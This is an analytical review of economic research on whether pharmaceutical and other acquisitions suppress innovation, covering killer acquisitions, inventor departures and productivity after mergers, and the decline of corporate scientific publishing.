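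Projects bought just below the limit were also less likely to reach the market. Only 1.8% of them did (one of 56), compared with 9.1% of those bought just above it (six of 66). There was no such difference around an arbitrary limit of $150 million. But these counts are small, and they cover all deals, not just overlapping ones. The clustering of deals just below the limit is harder to dismiss, but it may show only that buyers expected trouble from a review. A company that planned to develop the rival drug and charge more for both would have had the same reason to avoid a review.

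Cunningham and colleagues also find evidence against more innocent explanations. The decline was larger among targets with a single project, which suggests that acquirers weren't just keeping the best of several projects. Acquirers don't seem to have been buying for the technology, since their later drugs were no more chemically similar to the acquired drug than their earlier ones had been. They don't seem to have been buying for the scientists either, since only 22% of the targets' inventors later worked for the acquirer. Buyers also paid about as much for overlapping targets as for others, which suggests they weren't buying failing projects cheaply.

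These tests don't rule out one important alternative. An acquirer with an overlapping project has to choose between the target's drug and its own, even when the target has only one. It may drop the target's drug because its own is further along, or because its scientists already know why that approach tends to fail. Denicolò and Polo's argument about duplicate laboratories applies here too. But if this were the whole explanation, overlapping projects should also stop in crowded markets, and Cunningham and colleagues found no sign that they did. That makes it more plausible that acquirers buy rivals to stop their projects, but the evidence is weak because the difference between crowded and less crowded markets is only marginally significant.

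### How the share of killer deals is calculated

The paper's most quoted figure is that 5.3% to 7.4% of acquisitions are killer acquisitions. Nobody counted such deals. Cunningham and colleagues inferred the share from the difference in activity, by assuming that overlapping purchases are of two kinds. In a killer acquisition the project has no chance of continuing. In every other overlapping purchase it has the same 17.5% chance as a project in a non-overlapping purchase. If n is the share of killers, then

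13.4% = n × 0 + (1 − n) × 17.5%

so n is 23.4%. Overlapping purchases make up 22.7% of the total, and 23.4% of 22.7% is 5.3%. The higher figure comes from assuming that, without killing, overlapping projects would have continued as often as projects that nobody bought (19.9%).

Cunningham and colleagues call these estimates conservative because the true share would be higher if some killed projects show a little activity before they end, or if overlapping buyers are otherwise better at developing the drug. But the calculation attributes the entire shortfall to killing. If every overlapping acquirer meant to develop its new project but gave it slightly less money than an independent owner would have, because it also had its own drug to sell, the average could still be 13.4% without any killer acquisitions. Real purchases probably include both killed and underfunded projects, and the data on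 activity can't separate them.

The sampling error is also large. The 4.1-point gap has a standard error of 1.9 points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 7.8 points. That corresponds to a share of killer deals between roughly 0.5% and 10%.

The yearly count of 46 to 63 killer acquisitions is less reliable than the percentage. It comes from applying the percentage to a wider version of the database, in which about half of all projects were acquired, compared with 22% in the main sample. Using the wider version, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that banning overlapping acquisitions would let about 13 more projects a year continue and raise the industry's development rate by 4.3%. With the main sample's acquisition rate, the same formula gives an increase of about 1.8%.

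### Looking for killer acquisitions one at a time

In *Ex-post evaluation*, a study for the European Commission, Buccirossi, Marrazzo and colleagues (2024) looked for individual cases among drug deals from 2014 to 2018. They included licences and research agreements as well as mergers, because a company can gain control of a rival drug without buying its owner. They defined overlap by disease and mechanism, much as Cunningham and colleagues did. They counted a project as stopped if its owner said so in a registry of clinical trials, or if it had been inactive for at least two years and did not resume later.

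| Deals | Number |
|---|---|
| All drug deals found | 6,315 |
| Deals with enough information on the drugs involved | 3,193 |
| Deals with an overlap | 240 |
| Deals after which at least one overlapping drug stopped | 183 |
| Deals where the records gave no technical or medical reason | 92 |
| Deals remaining after closer checks | 89 |

It is unclear whether the 183 deals are as striking as Buccirossi and colleagues say. Most drug projects fail, and every overlap involves at least two drugs. If each of two drugs independently had a 50% chance of stopping for ordinary reasons, at least one would stop in 75% of deals, close to the actual figure of 76%. To show that the deals made a difference, the study would need to compare the drugs with similar pairs that stayed under separate ownership.

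The 89 deals at the end deserve a closer look. Of these, 37 were research agreements, where outsiders can't tell which partner gained the right to stop a drug. Another 26 were licences, and a text search identified only 12 of them as exclusive. A company with a non-exclusive licence usually can't prevent others from developing the drug. Excluding the research agreements and the other 14 licences leaves 38 deals over five years, 17 of which were mergers or acquisitions.

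That is 3.4 mergers or acquisitions a year, far below the 46 to 63 killer acquisitions a year that Cunningham and colleagues estimated. But the two counts cover different things. The Commission study left out projects that had not yet reached human trials, and many small companies sell before that stage. It also lacked information on almost half the deals and did not count a long delay as harm if the project later resumed.

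Buccirossi and colleagues then tried to determine the motive. They used a machine-learning method to look for features that set the suspicious cases apart. For mergers, it selected deals in which one drug was already on the market, the other was in mid-stage trials, and there were no more than three competitors. This is close to what the model of killer acquisitions predicts. But after the researchers read company reports, press articles and trial results, the motives for these deals were as unclear as for the rest. They could confidently rule out a killer acquisition in only three deals, where the drug was still in development. They concluded that public records usually can't settle the question and that investigators need the companies' internal documents.

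They also reviewed five mergers that the Commission had investigated and cleared, three of them with conditions. In every case, development of at least one overlapping drug later stopped. One deal had looked suspicious from public records, but they understood that the Commission had seen confidential information that removed the concern. In another, Johnson & Johnson's purchase of Actelion, the Commission's remedy depended partly on a partner company, which ended the collaboration. They thought a stricter condition would have made it more likely that the drug reached patients.

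European authorities may miss many of the deals that matter, because the Commission's usual thresholds depend on companies' sales and a start-up with no product has no sales. For a time the Commission accepted some cases from member states that had no power to review the deal themselves, but the European Court of Justice ruled against this in September 2024. Buccirossi and colleagues suggest a public register of drug deals and planned closures.

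### Why did diabetes projects stop?

Malek, Seldeslachts and Veugelers (2025), in *Are M&As Spurring or Stifling Innovation?*, asked whether the acquirer's knowledge matters as well as its products. They followed 1,345 diabetes projects between 1997 and 2017 and found 157 cases in which a project changed owners. They excluded mergers between large drug companies. They matched each acquired project with one at the same stage that nobody had bought and whose patents used similar language.

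Acquirers stopped 39% of the projects they bought, compared with 16% of the matched projects. The rate was highest for early-stage projects whose buyers had no diabetes research, at 45% compared with 8% of the matched projects. A company with no diabetes drug and no diabetes research has no sales in that market to protect, so the killer-acquisition motive can't explain why these projects were stopped. The buyers may have lacked the expertise to continue, or lost interest. They may also have bought weaker projects, which matching on patent language would not detect.

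Cunningham and colleagues' data show a similar pattern. Projects were less active after a non-overlapping purchase than if nobody had bought them (17.5% against 19.9%). Overlap lowered the figure by a further 4.1 points, but fewer than a quarter of purchases involved overlap. Averaged over all acquired projects, the decline that came with any purchase was 2.4 points and the extra decline from overlap was 0.9. If both estimates are right, more than two-thirds of the total decline had nothing to do with overlap. However, the general decline is uncertain. It was no longer statistically significant once Cunningham and colleagues separated out buyers that had a drug for the same disease with a different mechanism, and some of those purchases may also have been killer acquisitions.

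Malek and colleagues' most favourable result concerns buyers that already worked on diabetes and had projects close to the target's. The projects shared a mechanism, and their patents were more similar in wording than 95% of all pairs. The buyers stopped only 8% of these projects, compared with 50% of the matched ones. Malek and colleagues suggest the two research teams could build on each other's work. If so, overlap can protect a project when the buyer also understands the technology behind it.

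This result rests on only 13 acquired projects, and the 50% is an odd benchmark because only 16% of matched projects stopped across the whole sample. Malek and colleagues found no clear difference in the share that stopped when they compared the 13 with all the projects that nobody had bought. Acquired projects were about 12 percentage points less likely to stop when the buyer also had a diabetes drug on the market. But companies with such a drug stopped fewer projects anyway, which accounts for about 8 of the 12 points.

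The increase in patents is stronger evidence of a benefit. When the buyer had a diabetes drug on the market and the projects were close in both ways, the acquired projects and the buyer's own were more likely to receive new patents than projects outside any deal. Some of these patents could be defensive, but a company probably has little reason to pay to extend the protection of a project it plans to stop.

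The study provides little evidence about killer acquisitions themselves. Malek and colleagues count only two acquired projects that overlapped with a drug the buyer was already selling, which they say is how Cunningham and colleagues measured overlap. But Cunningham and colleagues also counted overlap with drugs the buyer was still developing. That definition gives 16 cases, still too few for a proper test. The buyers behind the favourable results were also not the leaders of the diabetes market, which have the most to lose from a new drug.

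### Reverse killer acquisitions

An acquirer can also stop its own project instead of the target's. In 2020 the economists Gregory Crawford, Tommaso Valletti and Cristina Caffarra used the term "reverse killer acquisition" for a purchase that replaces the buyer's own effort to innovate. They were writing about large technology companies, which often have the money and engineers to build a competing product but buy a start-up's instead. The acquired product may do very well, but the buyer never builds its own.

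Suppose a start-up and a large company are developing similar products, and each has an independent 50% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 75%, and the chance that both succeed and have to compete is 25%. If the large company buys the start-up and closes its own project, the chance of any product falls to 50% and the chance of competition falls to zero. The purchase could still be good for customers if the large company's money improved the start-up's chance of success, but that chance would have to rise from 50% to 75% just to make up for the lost project.

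Following only the start-up's project misses the harm in a reverse killer acquisition, because that project continues. Cunningham and colleagues' main test has this limitation, since it tracks only the projects that change owners. Buccirossi and colleagues did better by counting overlapping drugs that stopped on either side of a deal, but they could not see projects that a company decided not to start. Those are probably the most common loss in a reverse killer acquisition, because an acquirer that buys early never needs to set up its own team.

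Malek and colleagues tracked the buyers' existing diabetes projects as well as the acquired ones. Buyers later stopped 14% of their own projects, compared with 6% of matched projects at companies that bought nothing, as we would expect if some buyers were buying projects instead of developing their own. But when Malek and colleagues compared the buyers' projects with all the projects outside any deal, and adjusted for age, stage and mechanism, the gap shrank to less than 2 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They use "reverse killer acquisition" more favourably, for buyers that had a diabetes drug on the market and combined a closely related project with their own research. They found no sign that buyers in those deals had given up their own projects.

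## What happens to the scientists of an acquired company?

Most acquired drug projects that show no further development belong to buyers with no competing drug to protect, so the wish to stop a rival can explain only part of the research lost after acquisitions. Another explanation is that the scientists leave, or stay and get less done. A buyer takes over the acquired company's patents and laboratories, but much of what the scientists know is unwritten and depends on the colleagues they are used to working with.

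### Tracking scientists through their patents

*Acquisitions, inventors' turnover, and innovation* (Ornaghi and Cassi, 2026) studies 513 acquisitions of drug companies between 1988 and 2015. It uses European patent records, which name both the inventors and the company that applied, and links each person's patents to reconstruct the careers of 311,358 inventors who had filed in at least two different years.

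Changes of ownership make it hard to tell from patents whether a scientist stayed with a company. Patent databases often list the latest owner in place of the original applicant, so Ornaghi and Cassi restored the original names and worked out which companies belonged to which group in each year. A scientist who patented with Pharmacia in 1998 and with Pfizer in 2003 counts as having stayed, because Pfizer had bought Pharmacia in between. If a Pharmacia colleague's next patent was with Novartis, they call that a departure. They call it an exit when an inventor files no further patents with anyone.

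Inventors often stop patenting even without a merger. In Ornaghi and Cassi's data, half of inventors filed their last patent within five years of their first. They checked whether each inventor was still patenting five or ten years after starting, and whether the inventor's company was acquired soon after their last patent. Inventors at acquired companies were 7.6 to 17.5 percentage points more likely to have stopped than similar inventors elsewhere.

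The highest estimates come from a version that allows up to five years between an inventor's last patent and the acquisition. It counts someone who filed a last patent in 1998 at a company acquired in 2002 as an exit linked to the deal, though that person may have given up research long before it. The two-year version gives 7.6 to 11.5 points and is probably closer to the truth. But when Ornaghi and Cassi compared only closely matched inventors, one of the two-year estimates rose from 8.6 to 37.2 points. They treat this as confirmation of the main result, and it does support the direction of the effect, but the size is still uncertain.

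Inventors at acquired companies were also more likely to leave. Among inventors who patented again, 27% of those whose employer had been acquired since their previous patent had moved to another company, compared with 14% of the others. After adjusting for differences between the inventors and their companies, the gap was 12.2 to 18.9 percentage points. Ornaghi and Cassi don't claim that the acquisitions caused the whole gap, because patents show only that a person moved at some point between two filings. Some people will have left a struggling company before anybody bought it.

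Acquired companies were no better at keeping their most productive inventors than at keeping the others. Normally, the most productive fifth of inventors are 18 percentage points less likely than the rest to stop inventing. At acquired companies, according to the main estimates, they were about 4 points more likely to stop. They were also roughly as likely as the others to move to another company.

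This doesn't prove that the best scientists gave up science. An exit could mean that a scientist retired, changed careers, or kept the same job but produced nothing patentable. A productive inventor is also a natural choice to run a merged laboratory, and one who takes that job and stops filing patents looks the same in patent data as one who is out of work.

### How much less do they produce?

To measure output, Ornaghi and Cassi matched each inventor at an acquired company with two inventors at companies that had not been acquired. The matched inventors had started patenting in the same year, had filed the same number of patents over the previous five years, and worked for companies with similar numbers of patents.

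| Inventors at acquired companies | Patents in the 5 years before | Patents in the 5 years after | Matched inventors, 5 years after | Gap after the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed (all) | 4.04 | 3.23 | 4.20 | −23% |
| Stayed and patented with the buyer's inventors | 4.62 | 4.43 | 4.54 | −2% |
| Stayed but did not patent with them | 3.26 | 1.66 | 3.73 | −55% |
| Moved to another company | 3.39 | 1.51 | 3.72 | −59% |

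Ornaghi and Cassi calculate smaller losses, 11% for stayers and just over 30% for movers, because they divide the shortfall in patents by ten years of output, including the five years before the deal. Movers, for example, filed 2.21 fewer patents than their matches, which is 31% of the ten-year total but 59% of what the matches filed after the deal.

The larger figures better show how much patenting stops after a merger. They also make it harder to rule out a change in filing habits, since the 23% fall among scientists who stayed is within the 20% to 30% range that Ornaghi and Cassi give for whole companies after the largest deals.

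Most of the drop in patenting comes early. Scientists who stayed filed 30% fewer patents than their matches in the first three years, but only about 4% fewer in the fourth and fifth. Those who moved filed 72% fewer in the first three years and about 25% fewer in the fourth and fifth. This looks more like a disruption that people slowly recover from than a permanent cut in what they can do.

The movers were matched with scientists who had not changed employer. Anybody who starts a new job needs time to set up a laboratory and find collaborators, so the gap between the groups combines the ordinary effect of changing jobs with whatever the acquisition added. Comparing the movers with people who had changed jobs without an acquisition would separate these effects.

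The difference between the two groups of stayers is hard to interpret. Those who went on to work with the buyer's scientists lost almost nothing, and the small gap that remains could be due to chance. But they had been more productive before the deal, and they count as collaborators only because they filed a joint patent after it. Someone who files five patents has five times as many chances to be counted as someone who files one, so this method puts more of the productive scientists in the collaborating group even if collaboration does nothing.

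Some independent evidence suggests that collaboration helps. Li and Wang (2023), in *Interfirm Inventor Collaboration and Pathbreaking Innovation*, followed inventors through mergers between 1976 and 2019. Teams that combined the acquirer's and target's inventors produced more path-breaking patents than teams drawn from only one side. But managers presumably choose promising people and projects for joint teams, so this doesn't show that an acquirer could help a struggling scientist by assigning them a new colleague.

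### Why "manslaughter"?

Closing a research site is the most direct way for an acquirer to lose scientists. After Glaxo took over the British drug company Wellcome in the mid-1990s, it closed Wellcome's main UK research site at Beckenham, which employed about 1,500 scientists and other staff. Glaxo lost more research talent than it had expected. After buying Warner-Lambert and Pharmacia in the early 2000s, Pfizer shut major research operations in Michigan and Illinois. Everyone at a closed site, including the people the company most wants to keep, has to relocate, find another employer or give up the work.

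In their ProMarket article, Ornaghi and Cassi call such purchases "manslaughter acquisitions" because, unlike killer acquisitions, they damage research unintentionally, by driving away or unsettling the people who do it. The people who left went on to file patents that the merged company could have owned, which supports this reading. A buyer that was only clearing out weak staff would also have kept more of its best inventors.

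But data on inventors can't reveal a buyer's motive. If a buyer deliberately ended a rival's project, the project's scientists would leave as well, and the patent records would look the same. The journal paper takes no position on whether the losses were intended. It would help to compare deals in which the two companies' projects overlapped with deals in which they didn't, but Ornaghi and Cassi don't do this. Intended and unintended losses can also occur together, as at Beckenham, where Glaxo chose to close the site and then lost more people than it had planned to.

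Ornaghi and Cassi find that 73% of the inventors who patented again stayed with the merged company. Cunningham and colleagues had found that only 22% of the targets' inventors later worked for the acquirer, and took this as evidence that buyers weren't after the scientists. Ornaghi and Cassi think the 22% figure is improbable and probably comes from an unrepresentative group of inventors. If they are right, we can't use it to rule out that buyers wanted the scientists.

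They suggest that authorities reviewing a merger ask how credible the buyer's plans to retain researchers are, and whether it intends to close or move laboratories. They would have authorities look hardest at deals where a few inventors produce most of the work, or where research teams are closely connected.

### Why do the estimates differ?

Four other studies have measured how many more people leave after an acquisition. *The impact of biotech acquisitions on inventor productivity* (Verginer and Riccaboni, 2025) covers biotechnology companies, and *The Human Capital Reallocation of M&As* (Wang, 2023) covers many industries. *Organizational Mismatch* (Kim, 2020) and *Acquired employees versus hired employees* (Ng and Stuart, 2022) cover the staff of technology start-ups. Ng and Stuart's result is below the table because it is mainly about which staff leave.

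| Study | People followed | Compared with | Increase in leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ornaghi and Cassi | Inventors at 513 acquired drug companies | Inventors at drug companies that nobody bought | 12 to 19 points, among those who patented again |
| Verginer and Riccaboni | 15,318 inventors at 1,375 acquired biotechnology companies | Inventors at companies that buyers acquired later | 13.5 points, including people who stopped patenting |
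| Wang | 15,471 inventors at the targets of 803 deals | Similar companies that did not merge | About 5 points |
| Kim | 230,000 employees of 3,700 acquired start-ups | New hires at the same buyer in the same year | 22 points in the first year, much less by the third |

Verginer and Riccaboni have the best comparison group for judging the effect of an acquisition, because they compare acquired companies with companies that sold a few years later, which are better matches than companies that never sold. The two groups also showed similar trends before the deals. Ornaghi and Cassi say Verginer and Riccaboni's 13.5-point figure closely matches their own figure for departures, but the two measure different things. Verginer and Riccaboni count anyone who stopped patenting for the merged company, including a rise of 6.3 points in people who stopped patenting altogether, which leaves about 7 points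 for moves to other companies.

They also find that inventors at acquired companies filed about 13% fewer patents, and that patents weighted by citations fell by about 30%. (They quote 35% for the second figure, but their estimate is in logarithms, which overstates a fall of that size.)

They conclude that inventors who left were more productive than those who stayed, but in their own estimates leavers filed fewer patents both before and after the deal. The gap narrowed after the deal, most of all for young inventors and for those who had patented almost entirely with the target. The average for leavers also includes people who stopped patenting, so we can learn little from it about those who found a good job elsewhere.

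Wang's figure is lower partly because it covers a shorter window, from the year before the announcement to the year after completion. It also covers every industry, and drug companies may be more likely to close laboratories. Like Ornaghi and Cassi, Wang finds little sign that buyers get rid of weak inventors. The inventors who stayed mostly had skills that fitted the merged company's work.

Kim's figure is high because it compares acquired staff, who had no say in who bought their company, with new hires, who had just chosen the job. By the year after the deal, 34% of the acquired staff had left, compared with 12% of ordinary new hires of the same sex and similar age and pay. A buyer can therefore expect to keep fewer people by buying a team than by hiring one, but the comparison doesn't show how many would have left if the start-up had stayed independent.

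Whether people chose their new employer does seem to matter. Kim treated a company as more entrepreneurial if many of its former employees joined start-ups. Acquired staff were considerably more likely to leave when their old company was more entrepreneurial than the buyer, but new hires who made the same kind of move were not. Buyers also seemed to learn, since each earlier start-up purchase lowered departures after a mismatched deal by 0.9 points. The data don't show who quit and who was dismissed, but Kim excluded anyone who left within the first two quarters and found that acquired staff and new hires who left were about equally likely to become unemployed.

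Acquired start-ups also lose more of their senior people. Using more than 30 million résumés, Ng and Stuart found that the gap in departures between acquired staff and ordinary hires was larger for people with senior jobs or advanced degrees. Among drug inventors, however, the most productive were no more likely than others to change employer. Money may explain the difference. In Analysis Group's *Does Acquihiring Lead to Better Outcomes in the Technology Sector?*, Stuart notes that start-up staff often own shares, so the sale can make it easier for them to leave. Kim found that the extra departures among high earners began only in the second year, which fits the usual one-year wait before employees start to own their new shares.

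### Does the field lose what the company loses?

When a scientist moves to a rival, the merged company loses their research, but medicine may not. Ornaghi and Cassi's figures can be used to estimate roughly how much research moves and how much disappears. If the inventors who kept patenting would all have matched their controls without the deal, then of every 100 patents they would have filed over five years, the merged company still got 57, other companies got 10, and the remaining third were never filed. Including the inventors who stopped patenting would make the loss larger. Ornaghi and Cassi estimate that each additional inventor who stops means about two fewer patents over three years and three fewer over five.

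This probably overstates the loss to the field, since the matched inventors never changed jobs and some inventors at the acquired companies would have left anyway. It also leaves out useful work that doesn't lead to patents, such as teaching or university research.

Wang finds the opposite for inventors who left merging companies. They filed about 4% more patents than expected, and about 8% more when weighted by citations. Companies that hired them filed about 22% more patents than similar companies that had hired other people. Wang argues that the new hires caused this gain, based on differences between US states in how strictly courts enforce non-compete agreements, which stop employees from joining rivals.

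The two studies may disagree because they use different comparison groups. Wang seems to compare people who left merging companies with people who left other companies, so the usual harm from changing jobs cancels out. Ornaghi and Cassi compare people who left with people who stayed. Wang's leavers also appear to include the acquirers' own inventors, who outnumber the targets' inventors by 17 to 1, and someone who chooses to leave a large buyer may be in a stronger position than someone whose laboratory has closed. The gain at the hiring companies could also be partly a transfer, if the newcomers took jobs that other good inventors would have filled.

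*The Challenge of Retaining Startup Talent After an Acquisition* (Kim, 2024) describes acquired employees who left to start companies, some of which competed with the buyer. For example, managers who left Hybritech, a biotechnology company that Eli Lilly bought in 1986, founded other biotechnology companies in San Diego, so the region benefited from Lilly's loss. But this is a famous success, and the patent studies suggest that it isn't typical.

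Whether a field recovers the research lost in a merger depends partly on how many other employers there are. *Talent-Consolidating Mergers* (He and Xue, 2026) linked patents to US job and pay records for about 3,300 mergers between 2005 and 2017, which showed where people worked even when they filed no patents. Inventors at acquired companies became less likely to leave if a few companies employed most of the specialists in their field and the merger left even fewer, while other inventors became more likely to leave. Yet the patenting of those with few alternatives fell by about 20% more than that of the others.

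He and Xue's explanation is that a scientist with nowhere else to go has little bargaining power. Before a merger, a successful patent raised an inventor's pay by 3% to 4%. Afterwards, inventors with few alternatives got almost nothing for one, so they had less reason to try. Most of the fall in these inventors' patenting came from those who stayed at the merged company. Deals between companies with complementary research raised output, especially at the target. But where a merger leaves specialists with few other employers, low turnover may mean only that they have nowhere to go, and research lost to the company is also lost to the field.

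## Does long-horizon research suffer more than product development?

When scientists file fewer patents after a merger, they may be doing less work of every kind, or new managers may have moved them from long-term research to products that are nearly ready. Patent counts can't distinguish these explanations, because both research and product development can lead to patents. Economists who study the difference therefore use a company's papers as a rough measure of its research and its patents as a rough measure of its development.

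### Why distant research is easier to cut

Suppose a company demands a return of 10% a year on its investments. A payoff of 100 in three years is worth 75 to it today, and the same payoff in 15 years is worth 24. If the company then raises the return it demands to 15%, perhaps because it borrowed heavily to buy a rival, those values fall to 66 and 12. The three-year project loses about an eighth of its value, and the 15-year project loses about half.

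Long-horizon research is also harder to defend in a budget meeting. *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2019) points out that it has few intermediate milestones that are meaningful to non-experts. It therefore survives only where a company shields it from its business divisions' short-term targets. A merger can bring in managers who never agreed to that protection and don't know the scientists well enough to trust them.

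Rivals can also use the results of research more easily than the results of development. A company can patent a drug but can't easily patent a fact about how the body works, and its scientists usually publish such facts.

### Papers fell while patents rose

In *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2018) matched 4,608 listed American companies to 452,297 scientific articles that their employees wrote or co-wrote between 1980 and 2006. All the companies spent money on R&D and held at least one patent. Among companies that published at all, the average number of papers a year fell by about 60% over the period. The average number of patents roughly doubled.

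Part of the fall came from companies that went public during those years and did little science. Among the same companies followed over time, the decline was smaller, at about 20% a decade, or 25% for those already publishing in the early 1980s. These older publishers averaged about 19 papers a year at first and about 14 ten years later. IBM's paper count fell much more, from 1,212 in 1992 to 602 in 2006, while its yearly patents rose from 853 to 3,626.

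The number of papers in the most influential quarter of journals fell by more than 30% a decade, while the number in the least influential quarter hardly changed. Drug makers published more papers overall but fewer in the top journals. Some of the increase may be clinical studies, which they use to persuade doctors that a product works.

Arora and colleagues also looked at what buyers paid for 26,884 companies. In the earlier half of the deals, a target with twice as much published science sold for roughly 12% more, controlling for its patents and size. In the later half, published science added nothing to the price, though the amount buyers paid for patents did not fall. Stock market investors also came to value published science less. Among companies with long-established research, each paper was associated with about $900,000 of market value in the first decade and about $295,000 by the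 end of the second.

The price result is less solid than the number of deals suggests, because only 836 of the targets had ever published a paper, and most of those had published very few. But it matches the stock market evidence, which comes from a separate and much larger sample.

### Did companies stop researching, or stop publishing?

Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi doubt that much of the decline in publishing comes from companies continuing their research but keeping the results secret. They would expect a company worried about secrecy to hold back its applied papers first, since those are closest to products. *Killing the Golden Goose?* (2015), an earlier version of the study, sorted journals by how basic their subject matter was and found that the decline was in basic journals, not applied ones. The prices are also evidence against secrecy, because a buyer who planned to use a target's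 science in secret would still have paid for it.

Spending figures also point to a shift away from research. According to US government surveys, research fell from about 30% of business R&D in 1985 to below 20% in 2015. The amount companies spent on research still grew slightly between 1990 and 2010, though, while development spending kept growing. The surveys rely on each company to decide what counts as research.

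The combined evidence makes it unlikely that secrecy explains the whole decline, but the argument about journals depends on basic findings being of little immediate use to competitors. That is a reasonable assumption for chemistry in the 1990s but less reasonable for machine learning, where a new training method can go into a product within months.

Companies' patents cited scientific papers more often over time, and the average age of the cited papers stayed at about ten years. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi conclude that science remained useful for invention, but that doing it in-house had become less profitable, perhaps because universities and start-ups now supplied more of it.

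*The Rise of Absorptive Research in Corporate America* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea for 1945 to 1980, often remembered as the golden age of corporate laboratories. Even then, only a small fraction of companies did frontier research to make breakthroughs. A larger group did research mainly so that their staff could understand and use discoveries made elsewhere. Companies had less need for such laboratories once universities and start-ups began turning their own discoveries into products. On this account, much of what disappeared was never long-horizon research in the strict sense. But the 2015 version found that companies that published more also drew on slightly newer science in their patents, and that this advantage had not shrunk by 2007, which does not fit this account well.

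### When rivals use the results

Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020), in *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research*, tested whether rivals' use of a company's science discourages that company from doing more research. They linked about 800,000 papers that American manufacturers published between 1980 and 2015 to the patents that cite them. A citation from a company's own patent suggests that the research was useful in-house. A citation from another company's patent suggests a spillover, which they weighted more heavily the more closely the two companies competed.

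When a company's own patents cited its published research, that research added more to its market value and the company went on to publish more. The opposite held when rivals' patents cited it. Citations from rivals also grew faster over the period than citations from companies' own patents, which could help explain the long decline. In 2015 Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi had seen no evidence that the spillover problem was getting worse.

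Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto is the usual example. Apple and Microsoft made far more than Xerox did from the graphical interface that the centre's scientists developed. But the centre also produced the laser printer, which was close to Xerox's main business and earned back the investment.

Much of the leakage does no harm to the company that paid for the research. In an average year, a company with at least one cited paper received 8.6 citations to its papers from other companies' patents. Weighted by how closely the companies competed, the figure was 3.1, below the 3.9 from the company's own patents. The two kinds of use are also hard to separate, because the papers a company uses tend to be the ones others use. Papers that a company's own patents cited received about 1.1 citations from outside, compared with 0.1 for other papers.

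Arora, Belenzon and Sheer don't claim that the links are causal, though they tried to get closer to a causal estimate by using differences in state tax credits, which make R&D cheaper for some rivals than for others and are unrelated to how promising the science is. A harder problem is that their outcome is the number of papers. A company that sees rivals exploiting its papers can stop publishing without stopping the research. Their result therefore makes it more plausible that companies cut back on publishing rather than research, an explanation that Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi had tried to rule out.

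A merger between close rivals keeps some of these spillovers inside the company, but buying a business in an unrelated market does not help in the same way, because the two companies were not taking sales from each other.

### Pressure from shareholders

Mergers change who controls a company, but they also combine laboratories, move staff and cancel duplicate projects. Activist hedge funds buy a stake in a listed company, typically for about two years, and press its managers to raise the share price. Their campaigns make it possible to study the effect of control largely separately from those other changes. In *How Hedge Fund Activism Contributes to the Retreat from Corporate Science* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, January 2026), Elia Ferracuti, Kevin Standridge and Rahul Vashishtha summarise their study of what happens to research after these campaigns.

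Researchers compared companies that hedge funds had targeted with similar companies that they had not, before and after each campaign. The targeted companies published 14% to 20% fewer scientific articles over the following five years, and the decline was steepest in the most influential journals. The Fuqua School of Business' *How Hedge Fund Activism Leads Companies Away From Basic Research* reports a sample of 639 campaigns against 487 companies and says patenting stayed fairly steady. It puts the fall in papers at 20% to 30%, as does Duke Today's *The Activist Hedge Fund Effect* (2026). None of the three sources explains the difference, but the lower range is safer to use because it comes from the researchers themselves.

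Ferracuti and colleagues also looked at drug makers, partly to check whether companies had merely stopped publishing, since a company has to disclose a drug candidate whether or not it writes papers about it. They used a standard measure of chemical similarity to separate new compounds from close copies of existing ones. After a campaign, companies put forward 31% fewer new compounds and 133% more copies, with no change in the total. Together, these figures imply that copies rose from about 19% of candidates to about 44%.

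This is good evidence that long-horizon research fares worse under short-horizon owners, and the drug results make secrecy an unlikely explanation. But hedge funds are more likely to target companies whose research has been disappointing, and the managers might have cut that research anyway. The companies in the matched comparison group may not have the same record.

Brav, Jiang and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion from similar events in *How does hedge fund activism reshape corporate innovation?* In the five years after a fund intervened, companies reduced their R&D spending yet produced more patents, and those patents were cited more often. Both findings can be true, because managers under pressure may get more out of their applied work while dropping research that would not have paid off until the fund had sold its shares.

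Stock market pressure can't be the whole explanation either. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi found in 2015 that publications were falling about as fast at privately owned European companies as at listed ones. Still, American managers worried about how investors saw research. Ralph Gomory, a former research director at IBM, told Arora and his co-authors that the company played down its scientists' invention of the scanning tunnelling microscope, which won a Nobel Prize in 1986, because it feared its share price would drop.

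### What happens after an acquisition

Few studies count a company's papers before and after a merger, so the claim that mergers harm long-horizon research more than development rests mostly on inference. Corporate science has declined in general, buyers have stopped paying for it, and impatient owners cut it, so it is reasonable to expect mergers to reduce it too.

The 2018 study by Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi contains one direct count of acquired companies' papers, comparing the three years before each acquisition with the three years after. To keep track of companies that the buyer had absorbed, they included papers published under the buyer's name if one of the target's earlier authors had worked on them.

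| Acquisitions completed in | Target's papers afterwards | Target's patents afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1985–1996 | No change | Rose |
| 1997–2004 | Fell by about a third | No change |

For the later deals, papers fell and patents held up, as we would expect if buyers were keeping the development and dropping the science. But the count has no matched group of companies that weren't acquired. Papers were becoming rarer everywhere, and at 20% to 25% a decade, a typical company would have lost about a tenth of its papers over the four years between the midpoints of the two periods. That trend leaves a fall of more than a fifth unexplained. Patents were rising elsewhere, so the flat patent count may also hide a loss.

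Some of the remaining fall in papers must come from scientists who left, since what they publish at a new employer doesn't count. Small companies may also publish most when they are young and less as a product approaches the market, which is often when a buyer appears. The count is useful mainly for comparing papers with patents at the same companies.

Seru (2014), *Firm Boundaries Matter*, has a better comparison group but no data on papers. The study starts from a problem inside conglomerates, companies with several lines of business. Headquarters moves money between divisions but knows much less than a division's researchers about how their work is going. Researchers competing for this money have a reason to exaggerate. Headquarters knows this, so it avoids novel projects, where it is least able to check the researchers' claims.

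To test this, Seru compared the targets of friendly mergers that went through with the targets of friendly mergers that collapsed. Seru read news reports on each failed deal and kept only the deals that had failed for reasons unrelated to the target's research, such as the 1987 stock market crash. All the companies had attracted a buyer, which removes much of the worry that buyers pick unusual companies. If chance events decided which deals were completed, the targets of the failed deals show what would have happened to the acquired companies without a merger.

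Seru measured the novelty of a company's research by the average number of later citations to its patents. Novelty fell by about 60% at the acquired companies compared with the others. The whole decline came from diversifying mergers, in which the buyer was in a different line of business, and it was larger where the buyer already moved a lot of money between divisions. Seru also found that the targets of diversifying mergers produced fewer innovations.

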